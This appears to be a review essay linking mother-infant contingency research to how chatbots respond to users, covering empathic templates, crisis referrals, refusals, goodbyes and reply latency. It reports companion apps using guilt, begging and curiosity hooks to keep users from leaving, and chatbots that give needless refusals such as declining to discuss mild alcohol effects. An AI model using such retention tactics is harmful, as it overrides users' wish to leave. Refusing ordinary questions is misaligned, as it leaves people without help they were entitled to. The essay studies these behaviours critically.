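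The study tested 21 infants, so the true correlations could be much weaker than reported. The strokes were delivered by hand, so the infants may not have experienced them as perfectly matched. Maister and colleagues think they did, because even nine-year-olds can perceive a touch and a sight as simultaneous when they are 1.2 seconds apart. But mothers often respond within a second. If infants tolerate that much delay, they may recognise a mother as another person because her response differs from their own behaviour or sometimes fails to come, rather than because it comes late.

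The study also fits the theory, but it does not show that closer tracking can be harmful. The infants whose play was most coordinated had the weakest preference for perfect contingency, which is the healthy result according to the theory.

An experiment with 16 six-month-olds is more direct evidence against the idea that a closer match is worse. In *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* (Sauciuc, Zlakowska and colleagues, 2020), an experimenter interacted with each infant in four ways, for two minutes each. She copied the infant in three of them. In the fourth, she responded whenever the infant acted, but with a preset action such as waving and saying hello. The table gives the average number of seconds infants spent on each behaviour.

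| | Looking at her | Smiling at her | Approaching her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything, like a mirror | 92 | 34 | 21 |
| Copies everything, left and right swapped | 90 | 27 | 20 |
| Copies body movements, with a blank face | 73 | 17 | 17 |
| Responds in time with a different action | 60 | 18 | 5 |

Infants clearly liked close copying, and they tested it by repeating or varying their movements. They smiled less when the experimenter copied their movements but kept her face blank, so close copying did not make up for the missing emotion. In ordinary play with their mothers, 15 other infants looked and smiled about as much as infants did during the preset responses, so the preset responses were not an unusually dull comparison.

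This is compatible with Gergely and Watson, because a person who copies an infant still does so with a delay and a different body. It also concerns playful infants, and a baby who enjoys having its arm-waving copied may still be frightened when someone copies its panic. Sauciuc and colleagues note that findings for three-month-olds conflict, with infants paying more attention to imitation than to ordinary play in some studies and less in another.

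### Coordination at four months and attachment at one year

The main evidence that a caregiver can track an infant too closely comes from studies that follow infants to their first birthday and assess their attachment. Psychologists assess attachment in the Strange Situation, in which the caregiver briefly leaves the infant and then returns. Secure infants settle once the caregiver is back. Avoidant infants keep away, resistant infants seek contact but are hard to soothe, and disorganised infants have no consistent way of coping.

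To measure tracking, researchers have to separate a mother's response to her infant from her own habits. A mother who is smiling now will probably be smiling a second later, whatever the baby does. In simplified form, the calculation is

mother now = a × (mother a moment ago) + b × (infant a moment ago) + unexplained variation

The value of a describes how steady the mother's own behaviour is, and b describes how closely she follows the infant. Researchers can do the same calculation for how closely the infant follows the mother. Unlike the earlier contingency formula, this method works for behaviour that varies by degrees, such as how positive a face looks.

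Jaffe, Beebe and colleagues (2001) applied this approach to the rhythm of voices. They made 410 recordings of 88 four-month-olds, their mothers and a stranger, in pairs, at home and in a laboratory. A computer logged who was making a sound at each moment. The researchers then calculated how well the lengths of one partner's sounds and pauses predicted the other's, ignoring what the sounds expressed.

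Infants with moderate coordination were the most likely to be securely attached at twelve months. High coordination predicted resistant or disorganised attachment, and low coordination predicted avoidant attachment. Coordination with the stranger followed the same pattern as coordination with the mother and predicted attachment equally well. The stranger had no part in raising the infant, so something about the infant may explain part of the pattern.

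Jaffe and colleagues interpret very high coordination as vigilance. Partners who find each other hard to predict may monitor each other constantly, whereas looser coordination lets either one try something new. If so, tight coordination could be a symptom of a difficult relationship rather than its cause. However, infants who coordinated tightly with the stranger in the laboratory scored highest on a test of mental development. The researchers ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some of the detailed results may be due to chance.

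Hane, Feldstein and Dernetz (2003) found a similar curve in 35 mothers with four-month-olds. They measured how closely each mother coordinated with her infant when she vocalised at the same time without interrupting, and observers rated her sensitivity from a separate 45-minute video. The mothers rated most sensitive showed moderate coordination. This supports a midrange optimum, though the observers judged the mothers and not how well the infants coped.

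Other studies also link moderate tracking to secure attachment, but they disagree about high and low tracking. Beebe and colleagues describe work by Malatesta and others (1989), in which mothers of later secure infants responded to changes in the infant's face at a moderate rate, while mothers of later avoidant infants responded at a higher rate. Jaffe and colleagues, however, linked avoidant attachment to low vocal coordination. Voices and faces may work differently, in which case no single level of tracking is too much for both.

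Beebe and colleagues tested the midrange idea again with 84 mother-infant pairs, coding gaze, facial expression, touch and posture every second. The results supported it only in part. Insecure attachment went with higher coordination in some kinds of behaviour and lower coordination in others, which is different from both extremes of the same behaviour being harmful. Attachment had fewer links with how closely mothers followed their infants than with how closely infants followed their mothers or how steady each partner's own behaviour was.

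Some mothers of infants who later showed disorganised attachment smiled or looked surprised when their babies were distressed, and their facial expressions and gaze followed their babies' less closely. This fits the marked mirroring theory's requirement that a caregiver's response at least partly resemble the infant's feeling. It is also a reason not to assume that every pleasant response to distress is soothing.

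### Mismatch and repair

Mismatch is normal in ordinary play between mothers and infants, which helps make sense of a midrange optimum. Tronick (1989) estimated that they are in matching states, such as smiling at each other, about 30% of the time or less, and that they move in and out of these states every three to five seconds. In *Shared Pleasure in Early Mother‐Infant Interactions Predicts Infant Attachment Security* (2026), moments of shared joy lasted two seconds on average at four months of age, and about 13% of the pairs had none during the filmed play. Tronick argued that what matters is whether the pair can repair a mismatch.

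A repair might begin when a baby turns its head away from an exciting game. Infants look away partly to lower their arousal. If the mother responds by sitting back and waiting, the baby can calm down and look at her again. Some mothers in the study by Beebe and colleagues instead followed the infant with their heads and bodies as it turned, and the infant turned further. The researchers call this pattern "chase and dodge" and associate it with later resistant attachment. A mother who chases is highly contingent, because each of her movements depends on the baby's last one, but she prevents the baby from taking a break.

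Repair may also teach infants that distress ends and that their own behaviour helps to end it. They can learn this when they get upset, signal to a caregiver and then find the game going well again. A caregiver who never missed a signal would give them no such opportunity. Tronick reported that infants who experienced more repairs, and who kept signalling to their mothers during the still-face procedure, were more likely to be securely attached.

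The time a pair takes to repair a mismatch is a better measure than the number of repairs, because a pair can have many repairs only if it has many mismatches. *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels* (2022) used this measure with 58 mothers and infants, including 22 mothers with anxiety disorders. Pairs that took longer to return to matched interaction after the blank phase were more likely to have insecurely attached infants about a year later. The paper also cites earlier research linking slow repair to poorer regulation of behaviour and stress hormones. These outcomes are closer to emotion regulation than attachment is, although an infant who is hard to soothe would also slow repair.

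### An inverted U

If too little tracking leaves an infant without help and too much leaves it without room to act, regulation should be best somewhere in between. On a graph, the relationship would be an inverted U:

regulation = k + p × tracking − q × tracking²

Here p and q are positive, and regulation peaks when tracking equals p / 2q. A study that fits a straight line could miss the peak, because the rise on one side would cancel out the fall on the other. Finding a curve doesn't prove there is a peak, since the benefit of closer tracking might level off without reversing. Researchers also have to show that the most closely tracked infants do worse than those in the middle.

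There is reasonable evidence that infants do worse when a caregiver tracks them too loosely. The still-face and replay experiments show that losing a partner's responses upsets many infants. *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance* (2018), a review of research on mothers and infants, also cites studies in which mothers whose responses were more contingent on their infants' behavior had infants who looked at them more and showed more positive expressions.

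The evidence that a caregiver can track an infant too closely comes mainly from studies of vocal timing and a few small studies of faces. None of these studies assigned infants to low, medium and high levels of tracking and then measured how fast they settled. Most measured attachment instead, which early maternal behaviour does not reliably predict. *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions* (2025) describes one study that found no link between the two and another that linked less sensitive mothering to disorganised attachment.

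The inverted U is therefore a plausible hypothesis about regulation, though there is stronger evidence that very low tracking is harmful than that very high tracking is. The infant studies also can't show where the peak would be in a typed conversation, because they measured voices, faces and touch from one second to the next. They do suggest that an adult who tracks another too closely might, for example, respond to every hint of distress and give the other person no chance to change the subject.

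## Whether a chatbot's reply depends on what the user said

In a typed conversation, a chatbot adapts to the user mainly through the content of its replies. A reply that fits only part of the user's message is more common than one that misses it completely, which is rare.

### Topic, feeling and what the user wants

Suppose the woman waiting for her biopsy result writes that she can't stop thinking about tomorrow and doesn't want advice, but just needs to tell someone. A reply about biopsies depends on the topic of her message. A reply that addresses her fear, and would have been different if she had been angry at the hospital, depends on her feeling. A reply that leaves out advice depends on what she wants, and on another night she might want advice or want to stop talking. If the chatbot wrote a kind sentence about her fear and then listed six ways to cope with the wait, it would respond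 to her topic and feeling but ignore her request.

Today's language models are likely to give replies that don't fit what the user wants. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) analysed how six models from three families answer people who seek empathy, and found that they reliably follow a template. They paraphrase the message and validate the feeling, then repeatedly give advice and information, paraphrasing again to connect the advice to the person's situation. The paraphrasing keeps each reply on topic, but the advice does not suit someone who only wants to be heard.

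Chatbots' replies depend to some extent on what the user said. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes soothing, reframing (changing how the user interprets the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's view of what caused it or who was wrong). Replies to people who were venting contained more soothing and more endorsement than replies to people who asked for advice. Someone who vents about her sister may therefore get the comfort she wanted, but also agreement that her sister was wrong.

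### Matching replies to messages

The contingency formula covers only yes-or-no events. To measure how far the whole content of a reply depends on the message, a researcher can test whether a judge is able to tell which message it answers. The judge, who may be a person or a language model, sees one message and four replies in random order. One is the true reply, and the chatbot wrote the other three in answer to other messages. A judge who guesses will be right a quarter of the time, so

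matching score = (share correct − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)

The score is 1 if the judge is always right and about 0 if the judge does no better than guessing. A chatbot that sent everyone the same reply would score about 0, however kind the reply was.

The other messages determine which kind of contingency the test measures. If they are about exams, divorces and noisy neighbours, the judge can succeed by topic alone. If all four messages are about a biopsy, but one writer is frightened, one angry, one numb and one relieved, the judge needs a reply that fits the writer's feeling. If all four writers are frightened about a biopsy and differ only in what they ask for, the reply has to fit the request.

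| What differs between the messages | Correct matches | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 17 of 20 | 0.80 |
| Feeling | 11 of 20 | 0.40 |
| What the user wants | 7 of 20 | 0.13 |

This imaginary chatbot follows the topic well but largely ignores requests. Seven correct matches could easily be luck, since guessing would produce five on average. A real test would need a few hundred messages.

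Paraphrasing can inflate the score. A reply that opens by repeating the user's words is easy to match to the user's message even if the rest is generic, so the researcher should also run the test with the paraphrases removed. Like the contingency formula, the score doesn't measure the quality of the reply.

Computer scientists have built similar tests for online arguments. *Who Responded to Whom* (2021) compared programs that score how well a reply fits an earlier statement. One of the simplest converts the words in each into numbers, averages them, and measures how similar the two averages are. It would take little computing power to run on chat logs, but it would mostly measure whether the two messages share a topic.

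### Experiments that changed warmth

To test whether contingency affects users' emotions, a researcher would have to vary contingency while keeping the chatbot equally warm. The closest experiments varied warmth instead. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) had 163 people chat with a chatbot about anything they liked. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* that the chat lasted eight minutes and that the researchers used background instructions to create three versions of the chatbot: one that was warm and empathetic, one that was factual and avoided emotional language, and one that kept its default manner.

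People who talked to the warm version felt closer to it, rated it as more empathetic and more human-like, and reported a stronger sense of belonging. The default and factual versions got similar ratings.

The second experiment, with 158 people, kept the warm and factual versions and also varied the questions the chatbot asked. Some participants got small talk, and others got personal questions adapted from an exercise that psychologists use to create closeness between strangers. The warm style again increased closeness. The personal questions did so only indirectly, along the path

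deeper questions → more self-disclosure → higher perceived responsiveness → more closeness

Telari and colleagues randomly assigned the questions and the style, but they couldn't assign how much people disclosed or how understood they felt. People who open up easily may also feel understood easily, so the later steps of the path are less certain than the first.

A more basic flaw in the experiments as tests of contingency is that the factual chatbot also answered what people wrote. Its replies might have been just as easy to match to their messages as the warm chatbot's. The results therefore show what warmth adds to a chatbot that already responds to what the user says. They also concern only closeness and satisfaction, so they don't show whether an upset person would have calmed down.

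Other comparisons have similar problems. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a human. How people felt afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, not on whether they thought it was human. This result does concern emotion, but it doesn't show whether it matters that a reply depends on what the person said, because a less supportive partner may still respond to exactly that.

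*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* compared a chatbot with a control app that did not converse at all, so it cannot isolate the effect of replies that depend on what the user said. Of the people who used the chatbot, 61.7% reported a sudden insight, against 19.3% of those who only answered surveys. Some of that difference could come from the chatbot's questions or its ideas about breakups, which might have helped just as much in print.

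A version of the replay procedure would be a cleaner test. All participants would talk to the same warm chatbot, but for a few turns in the middle, half would get replies the chatbot had written to someone else. Those replies would have to come from conversations about the same topic but with a different feeling or request, because a user who mentions a biopsy and gets a reply about an exam will conclude that the software is broken.

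### Two weeks with a companion agent

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* followed 19 adults who used a companion agent called PAIR for 14 days, in 1,093 sessions. In each session, the user described an event and rated their feelings. The agent estimated those feelings from the text and chose a way to help based on the emotion's intensity and the user's control over the situation. After a conversation of about ten turns, the user rated their feelings again on the same nine-point scales.

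The average changes depended on how people felt at the start.

| State at the start | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious or agitated | +1.88 | −0.55 |
| Dejected or flat | +1.21 | +0.78 |
| Excited or energised | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Calm or content | +0.30 | +0.91 |

Anxious users became calmer and dejected users became livelier, which is what good regulation should look like. But the study had no control group, and extreme ratings tend to become more moderate even without help. The researchers suggest comparing the agent with unguided journaling.

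Arousal rose by nearly a point among calm users, which may be welcome in the morning but unhelpful just before sleep.

In PAIR's conversations, the agent always asked about the situation first, then acknowledged the emotion, then suggested something to do. Fourteen of the 19 participants said that its follow-up questions helped it reach an accurate interpretation. The agent also estimated participants' feelings in numbers, but participants never saw these estimates, and their accuracy was almost unrelated to how understood participants felt. That feeling seems to have come from the questions and the acknowledgement.

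This is a good reason to explore before advising, but it is weaker than it looks. Almost every session began with exploration, so the study can't compare exploring first with advising first. Sessions in which users felt better understood were followed by slightly larger gains in valence (a correlation of 0.13).

When users rated the agent's understanding at 4 or below out of 7, they could write a correction, and 37 of these corrections concerned something the agent had got wrong. Fifteen were about the emotion, eight about the situation, eight about something it had misremembered, and six about the kind of help. Apart from the memory errors, these correspond closely to feeling, topic and what the user wants.

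Twelve participants had sessions both with and without corrections. From similar starting levels, their valence fell by an average of 0.27 points in sessions with corrections and rose by 0.56 in sessions without them. Being misunderstood may have cancelled the benefit. But users wrote their corrections after rating their mood, so people who already felt worse may have judged the agent more harshly.

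Some of the errors arose because the agent had only text to work with. Its estimates correlated at 0.67 with users' own ratings of valence but only 0.24 with their ratings of arousal. It often detected that someone was unhappy but not how worked up they were, and eight participants said that it exaggerated or flattened their feelings. One began choosing milder words to stop it from overreacting.

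Nine participants said their corrections didn't last, or that they eventually stopped making them. Another found the advice repetitive and began to share less. This can become a vicious circle, because shorter and vaguer messages give the chatbot less to respond to.

Participants also wanted different things on different occasions. One sometimes only wanted to hear that things would be okay, another wanted a push, and a third found solutions overwhelming when she still wanted to talk. The agent chose its strategy based on the user's emotion and situation, but two people equally anxious about the same exam may want opposite kinds of help.

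### Long lists and short replies

Tsai, Cherng and Liao (2026), in *Moodie*, tested a chatbot that let users choose the kind of help they received. The participants suffered from fear of missing out, the anxiety that others are having rewarding experiences without them. Ten used Moodie for a week and could switch between emotional support and practical suggestions by typing the name of the one they wanted. Eleven used GPT-4o, the model Moodie ran on, without special instructions.

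All the GPT-4o users said its replies lacked emotional depth and were too formal. One sometimes needed only a short response to let out her feelings, but the chatbot sent a long one, and once she felt less emotional she didn't know how to answer it. Another complained that the support came at the beginning and end of each reply, with a list in between. Moodie's users described it as more like a friend.

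Yet fear of missing out, self-blame and rumination fell by similar amounts in both groups. With so few participants, Tsai and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference, and without an untreated group they can't show that either chatbot caused the improvement. Moodie also had a warmer manner, so its users may have preferred it for that rather than for the choice it gave them. In this study, a better fit had a clearer effect on users' opinions of the chatbot than on their emotions.

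In an earlier survey of 15 people by the same researchers, one respondent preferred emotional support when overwhelmed and practical suggestions when calmer. If this is common, the best kind of reply changes during a conversation, and a setting the user picks once at the start would soon be wrong.

### Refusals and stock crisis messages

Companies sometimes deliberately make a chatbot's reply depend less on what the user said. If a user mentions suicide, most companies want the chatbot to give details of a crisis line whatever else the message contains, and since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to refer such users to crisis services. This uniformity causes difficulties from the second reply onward, but it is sensible for the first, because overlooking one person in danger is worse than giving a phone number to many who don't need it.

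Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused suggestions of outside help up to ten times in total, and then changed the subject. In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals.

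The contingency formula would give the higher score to the chatbot that stopped making the referral, because its behaviour depended on what the user had said. The higher score doesn't make it safer, because a person in danger may ask for something that leaves them in danger, and the chatbots that gave up sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Repeating a referral the user has already refused is hardly better. A chatbot could instead ask what makes calling difficult, which responds to the refusal without giving in to it. Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked anything of the kind.

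The seriousness of the disclosure affected later replies more than early ones. Chatbots kept recommending help through only 1.26 more refusals when the user had expressed an intent to act than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. But after the change of subject, the odds that they recommended help again were ten times as high for users who had expressed an intent to act.

No people took part in this audit, so it can't show how such replies feel to users. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One man recalled telling a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a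 doctor. Its reply addressed the alcohol but not his point about getting older. He felt patronised and no longer thought the chatbot was on his side.

Others described shame, anger and a sense of losing a friend. One woman preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because she could at least recognise them and work out what had triggered them.

The survey ratings were milder than the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users and professionals together rated the short-term effect of the refusals they read about at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07, both close to neutral. Tang and colleagues took these examples from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post bad experiences. One man was angry and sad when a chatbot refused to continue, but later decided it had been right to send him for help and wished he had listened sooner.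 So a refusal can make someone feel worse at first and still lead to better care.

Whether a referral leads someone to get help depends partly on why they chose a chatbot. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. Many lacked access to a professional or feared burdening other people, so a stock message telling them to contact someone would have sent them back to the option they had ruled out. According to the paper, the American crisis line 988 reduces immediate risk, but referrals in search results do little to make people call.

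Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress caused when a chatbot suddenly cuts off an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They propose that the chatbot acknowledge the feeling, explain the limit as its own, and offer two to four safe options, such as a grounding exercise or help drafting a message to a friend. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data on whether it calms users. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends a similar response after finding that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or leaves. Both proposals would add to the refusal what research on infants and caregivers calls repair.

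### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye, which is an unusually clear statement of what a user wants. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving, 200 times in each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

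Only about 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye. The rest responded to it, for example by objecting that the user was leaving too soon. These replies depended on what the user said but worked against the user's attempt to leave, like the mother who keeps following an infant that has turned away to calm down. An adult may also close an app to calm down.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, though the neutral farewell was slightly different, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to quit such an app.

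| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. The promise of one more thing kept people by making them curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, often to correct the chatbot or protest. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot as they left.

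In another experiment, a chatbot's promise of one more thing kept people talking equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so the tactic doesn't require an established relationship. It raised curiosity and didn't change enjoyment. It also didn't make people significantly more inclined to quit, so it is the tactic a company is most likely to keep. A company that judged its support by conversation length would count it as a success.

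These experiments show that a reply can be closely tied to the user's message and still provoke anger. But the participants were paid volunteers with no particular reason to be upset, and De Freitas and colleagues did not measure how long the anger lasted. Someone trying to end a conversation to calm down might react more strongly, or might be glad of an excuse to stay.

### When no answer comes

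Silence is the most complete loss of contingency. PsyPost describes an experiment by Smith and Williams (2004) in which people exchanged text messages with others who then stopped replying. Those who got no replies were angrier and in a worse mood, even though they couldn't know they were being ignored on purpose and could have blamed a technical fault. The possibility of an innocent explanation evidently doesn't keep people from being upset when the silent partner is a person.

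Being ignored by a chatbot might hurt, but there is little evidence either way. In *Emotional Responses to Exclusionary Behaviors in Intelligent Embodied Augmented Reality Agents* (Apostolou, Milata and colleagues, 2024), people talked with two ChatGPT-driven avatars that were meant to exclude them. Only six people took part, too few to estimate how much this hurts. In everyday use, a chatbot is usually silent for only a few seconds before it replies.

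## How long the user waits for a reply

A chatbot that replies within a few seconds is quick, though the same pause would be long in spoken conversation. People usually start talking about a quarter of a second after the other person stops, which is less time than they need to name an object in front of them. They therefore have to plan their answer and predict when the other person will finish while still listening, so a prompt reply is some evidence that a person was paying attention. A chatbot's speed depends on the model and how busy the company's servers are, but users may still interpret a prompt reply as a sign of attention.

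### Gaps in human conversation

For *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (2022), Templeton, Chang and colleagues recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 students, most of whom had never met. After each conversation, both students rated how enjoyable it had been, then watched a video of it and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment.

Students enjoyed conversations more, and felt more connected, when the gaps before replies were shorter. When a conversation's average gap was one standard deviation longer, enjoyment was 0.35 standard deviations lower and connection was 0.28 standard deviations lower. Within a single conversation, connection was also slightly higher in the half-minutes with quicker replies (the coefficient was −0.03 for strangers and −0.07 for friends).

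Between strangers, the partner's reply time predicted how connected a student felt (−0.22) better than the student's own reply time did (−0.08, which could be chance). Getting quick replies may therefore matter more than giving them. But partners may also reply faster when they are enjoying the conversation, so quick replies could be a result of the connection. They could also be a by-product of listening well, since in *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, people who did more to validate what their partner said also replied faster (−0.22).

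To isolate the effect of gaps between turns, Templeton and colleagues edited six short recordings of conversations. The gaps averaged 279 milliseconds in the original versions, 56 when cut to a fifth of their length, and 557 when doubled. Each of 450 listeners heard one version of each recording. When the gaps were shorter, listeners thought the speakers enjoyed the conversation more and felt more connected. Doubling the gaps made the speakers seem to enjoy it less, but didn't reliably make them seem less connected. The words and voices were identical, so the gaps alone changed the listeners' judgements. However, the listeners were judging other people's conversations, so the experiment can't show how it feels to wait for a reply.

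How people experience longer silences depends on their relationship. In *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied gaps of more than two seconds in many of the same recordings. Going into such a gap, strangers felt less connected (−0.58) and friends felt more connected (0.49). Friends' long gaps more often contained laughter, while strangers were more likely to change the subject afterwards. The paper also cites therapists who deliberately stay silent to encourage reflection and convey empathy.

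What counts as a long gap also depends on the community. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half of the silences in conversations in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, lasted more than 0.9 seconds. A pause that seems awkward to an American student could be ordinary in a Garrwa conversation.

### Infants and a one-second delay

In the replay experiments, the mother's behaviour no longer depended on the infant's. Henning and Striano, in *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing*, let the mother respond to her infant and changed only the timing. Infants of three and six months saw their mothers on a screen, live for two minutes and with a one-second delay for another two, in varying order.

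The infants looked at their mothers 57.9% of the time when the picture was live and 41.9% when it was delayed. Their smiling and vocalising did not differ reliably. They evidently noticed the delay. There is no sign that it upset them, but the researchers did not score distress separately. When the researchers delayed the infant's picture instead, the mothers' behaviour didn't change.

Parents usually respond to an infant within one or two seconds. According to earlier research that Henning and Striano cite, infants can detect that an event depends on their own behaviour only if it follows within about three seconds. After a long delay, a parent's response may therefore seem to an infant as if it no longer depends on its behaviour. In a typed chat, an adult's message stays on the screen, so she can still see that a reply answers it a minute later. Findings about infants' tolerance of delay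 therefore don't provide a time limit for chatbots.

### Experiments with chatbots and spoken agents

In one experiment, people preferred the slower replies. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people complete three tasks with a chatbot, such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home. Each person had a fixed wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply. The rest of the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

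People who waited 2 seconds for replies rated them as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The 2-second group also rated the replies as less useful than the 9-second group did, but the 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ reliably from either group's. Neither trust nor the number of messages people sent varied with the wait.

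Slower replies from spoken agents made a worse impression. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wore a virtual-reality headset and talked to nine characters, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. The characters began to answer after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters only stood and waited before answering, people found the slowest ones less engaging and less competent than the fastest, and were less willing to talk to them again.

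Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above four seconds degrade the experience. The evidence for that exact limit is thin, because only the ratings for perceived speed and engagement fell reliably when the delay rose from 4 to 6.5 seconds. In some conversations, the AI character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see" during the wait. This made the reply seem faster but did not reliably improve the other ratings.

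Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, tested much longer delays with a companionship chatbot. In Taiwan, 160 people messaged it for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. Half of the groups got almost instant replies, reported as about three seconds in one part of the paper and a tenth of a second in another. The others waited a random time between 10 and 60 seconds.

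| Average score out of 7 | Instant | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults: satisfaction | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Younger adults: intention to use | 4.33 | 3.43 |
| Older adults: satisfaction | 3.89 | 4.20 |
| Older adults: intention to use | 4.73 | 4.64 |

Younger adults clearly preferred instant replies and disliked waiting, while older adults seemed to tolerate the wait. Wang and Lo conclude that older adults preferred delayed replies, but their data don't establish this. The older groups' satisfaction differed by only 0.31 points, which could easily be chance given the groups' size and the spread of their scores, and their intention to use the chatbot was almost the same.

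Outside the laboratory, slow replies seem to make people leave sooner. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. It used delays caused by congestion, which are largely unrelated to answer quality. Each doubling of the first wait reduced the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. The same tendency appeared in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies. On the French site, slower answers did not win noticeably more votes, so visitors showed no detectable sign of crediting them with extra thought.

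The website sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of word by word. The same texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared word by word and 29% when they appeared all at once, and visitors more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. A stored crisis message that appears all at once might also seem more generic than it is, though Chen and colleagues did not study emotional support.

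### Why the results conflict

It is odd for a virtual character to look at someone for six seconds without speaking. The same delay is less strange in a chat window with a blinking cursor, where the user can also reread her message or look away. But the lack of a signal that a reply is coming can't fully explain the poor ratings in virtual reality, because Maslych and colleagues also tested a loading icon with a sound, and it didn't reliably help.

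People also expect different speeds for different purposes. Someone who asks for help choosing between two job offers may think a good answer takes time. In a messaging app, waiting a minute for a friend's reply is normal, but younger adults may expect software to reply immediately. Wang and Lo suggest that older adults take longer to process information and so find a slower pace more comfortable. Four characters replied to every message in their experiment, so the delays could also have kept the replies from arriving all at once.

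The most important difference is probably what people think the chatbot is doing. Of the 140 people in Tan and colleagues' experiment who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while 14% suspected a technical problem. About 45% said the delay made little or no difference. Fast replies can also be unwelcome. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment in which human staff replied to customers whom a chatbot had just misunderstood. When the replies came very quickly, customers took this as a sign that they were still talking to the chatbot, and their sentiment fell.

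An upset user might interpret a pause differently from someone who is writing a slogan. The woman with the biopsy may take a nine-second wait as a sign of care when she asks what her symptoms could mean, but as a sign that no one is there when she writes "are you there?" Between people, a longer pause before answering a request can suggest reluctance. Users may plausibly read reluctance into a chatbot's pause after an embarrassing confession, but researchers would have to test this with people who are confiding something.

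### Emotion and the body

These experiments mostly measured what people thought of the system or how long they used it.

| | Opinions or behaviour | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Fast replies seemed less thoughtful | One rating of frustration, no detectable change |
| Maslych and colleagues | Slow agents made a worse impression | One rating of discomfort, worse at 6.5 than at 1.5 seconds |
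| Wang and Lo | Delay put off younger adults | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Slow replies led to fewer follow-up questions | Not measured |

The frustration rating covered insecurity, discouragement, irritation, stress and annoyance, and its averages stayed between 10 and 17 out of 100. The discomfort rating asked whether people had felt "awkward, scared, and strange" with the agent. Of these measures, it comes closest to showing an effect on emotion, but the effect was small and the people were calm to begin with. None of these experiments shows whether a slower reply helps or hinders someone who is trying to calm down.

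In *Attentional and Behavioral Disengagement as Coping Responses to Technostress and Financial Stress*, people's hearts beat faster during a financial decision task when the computer responded after short random delays than when it responded immediately. But the researchers introduced time pressure along with the delays, so either could have caused the change. Heart rate did not rise further when the delays became longer. The researchers relate this pattern to attention, and a faster heartbeat does not necessarily mean distress.

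*Impact of delayed response on wearable cognitive assistance* describes an experiment in which students followed instructions from a wearable assistant. The students slowed down as the assistant's responses became slower. If chatbot users also adjust to the pace of replies, a slightly slower chatbot might help an agitated person write less frantically. But the delay might equally leave them staring at the screen, and typing more slowly doesn't necessarily mean they feel calmer.

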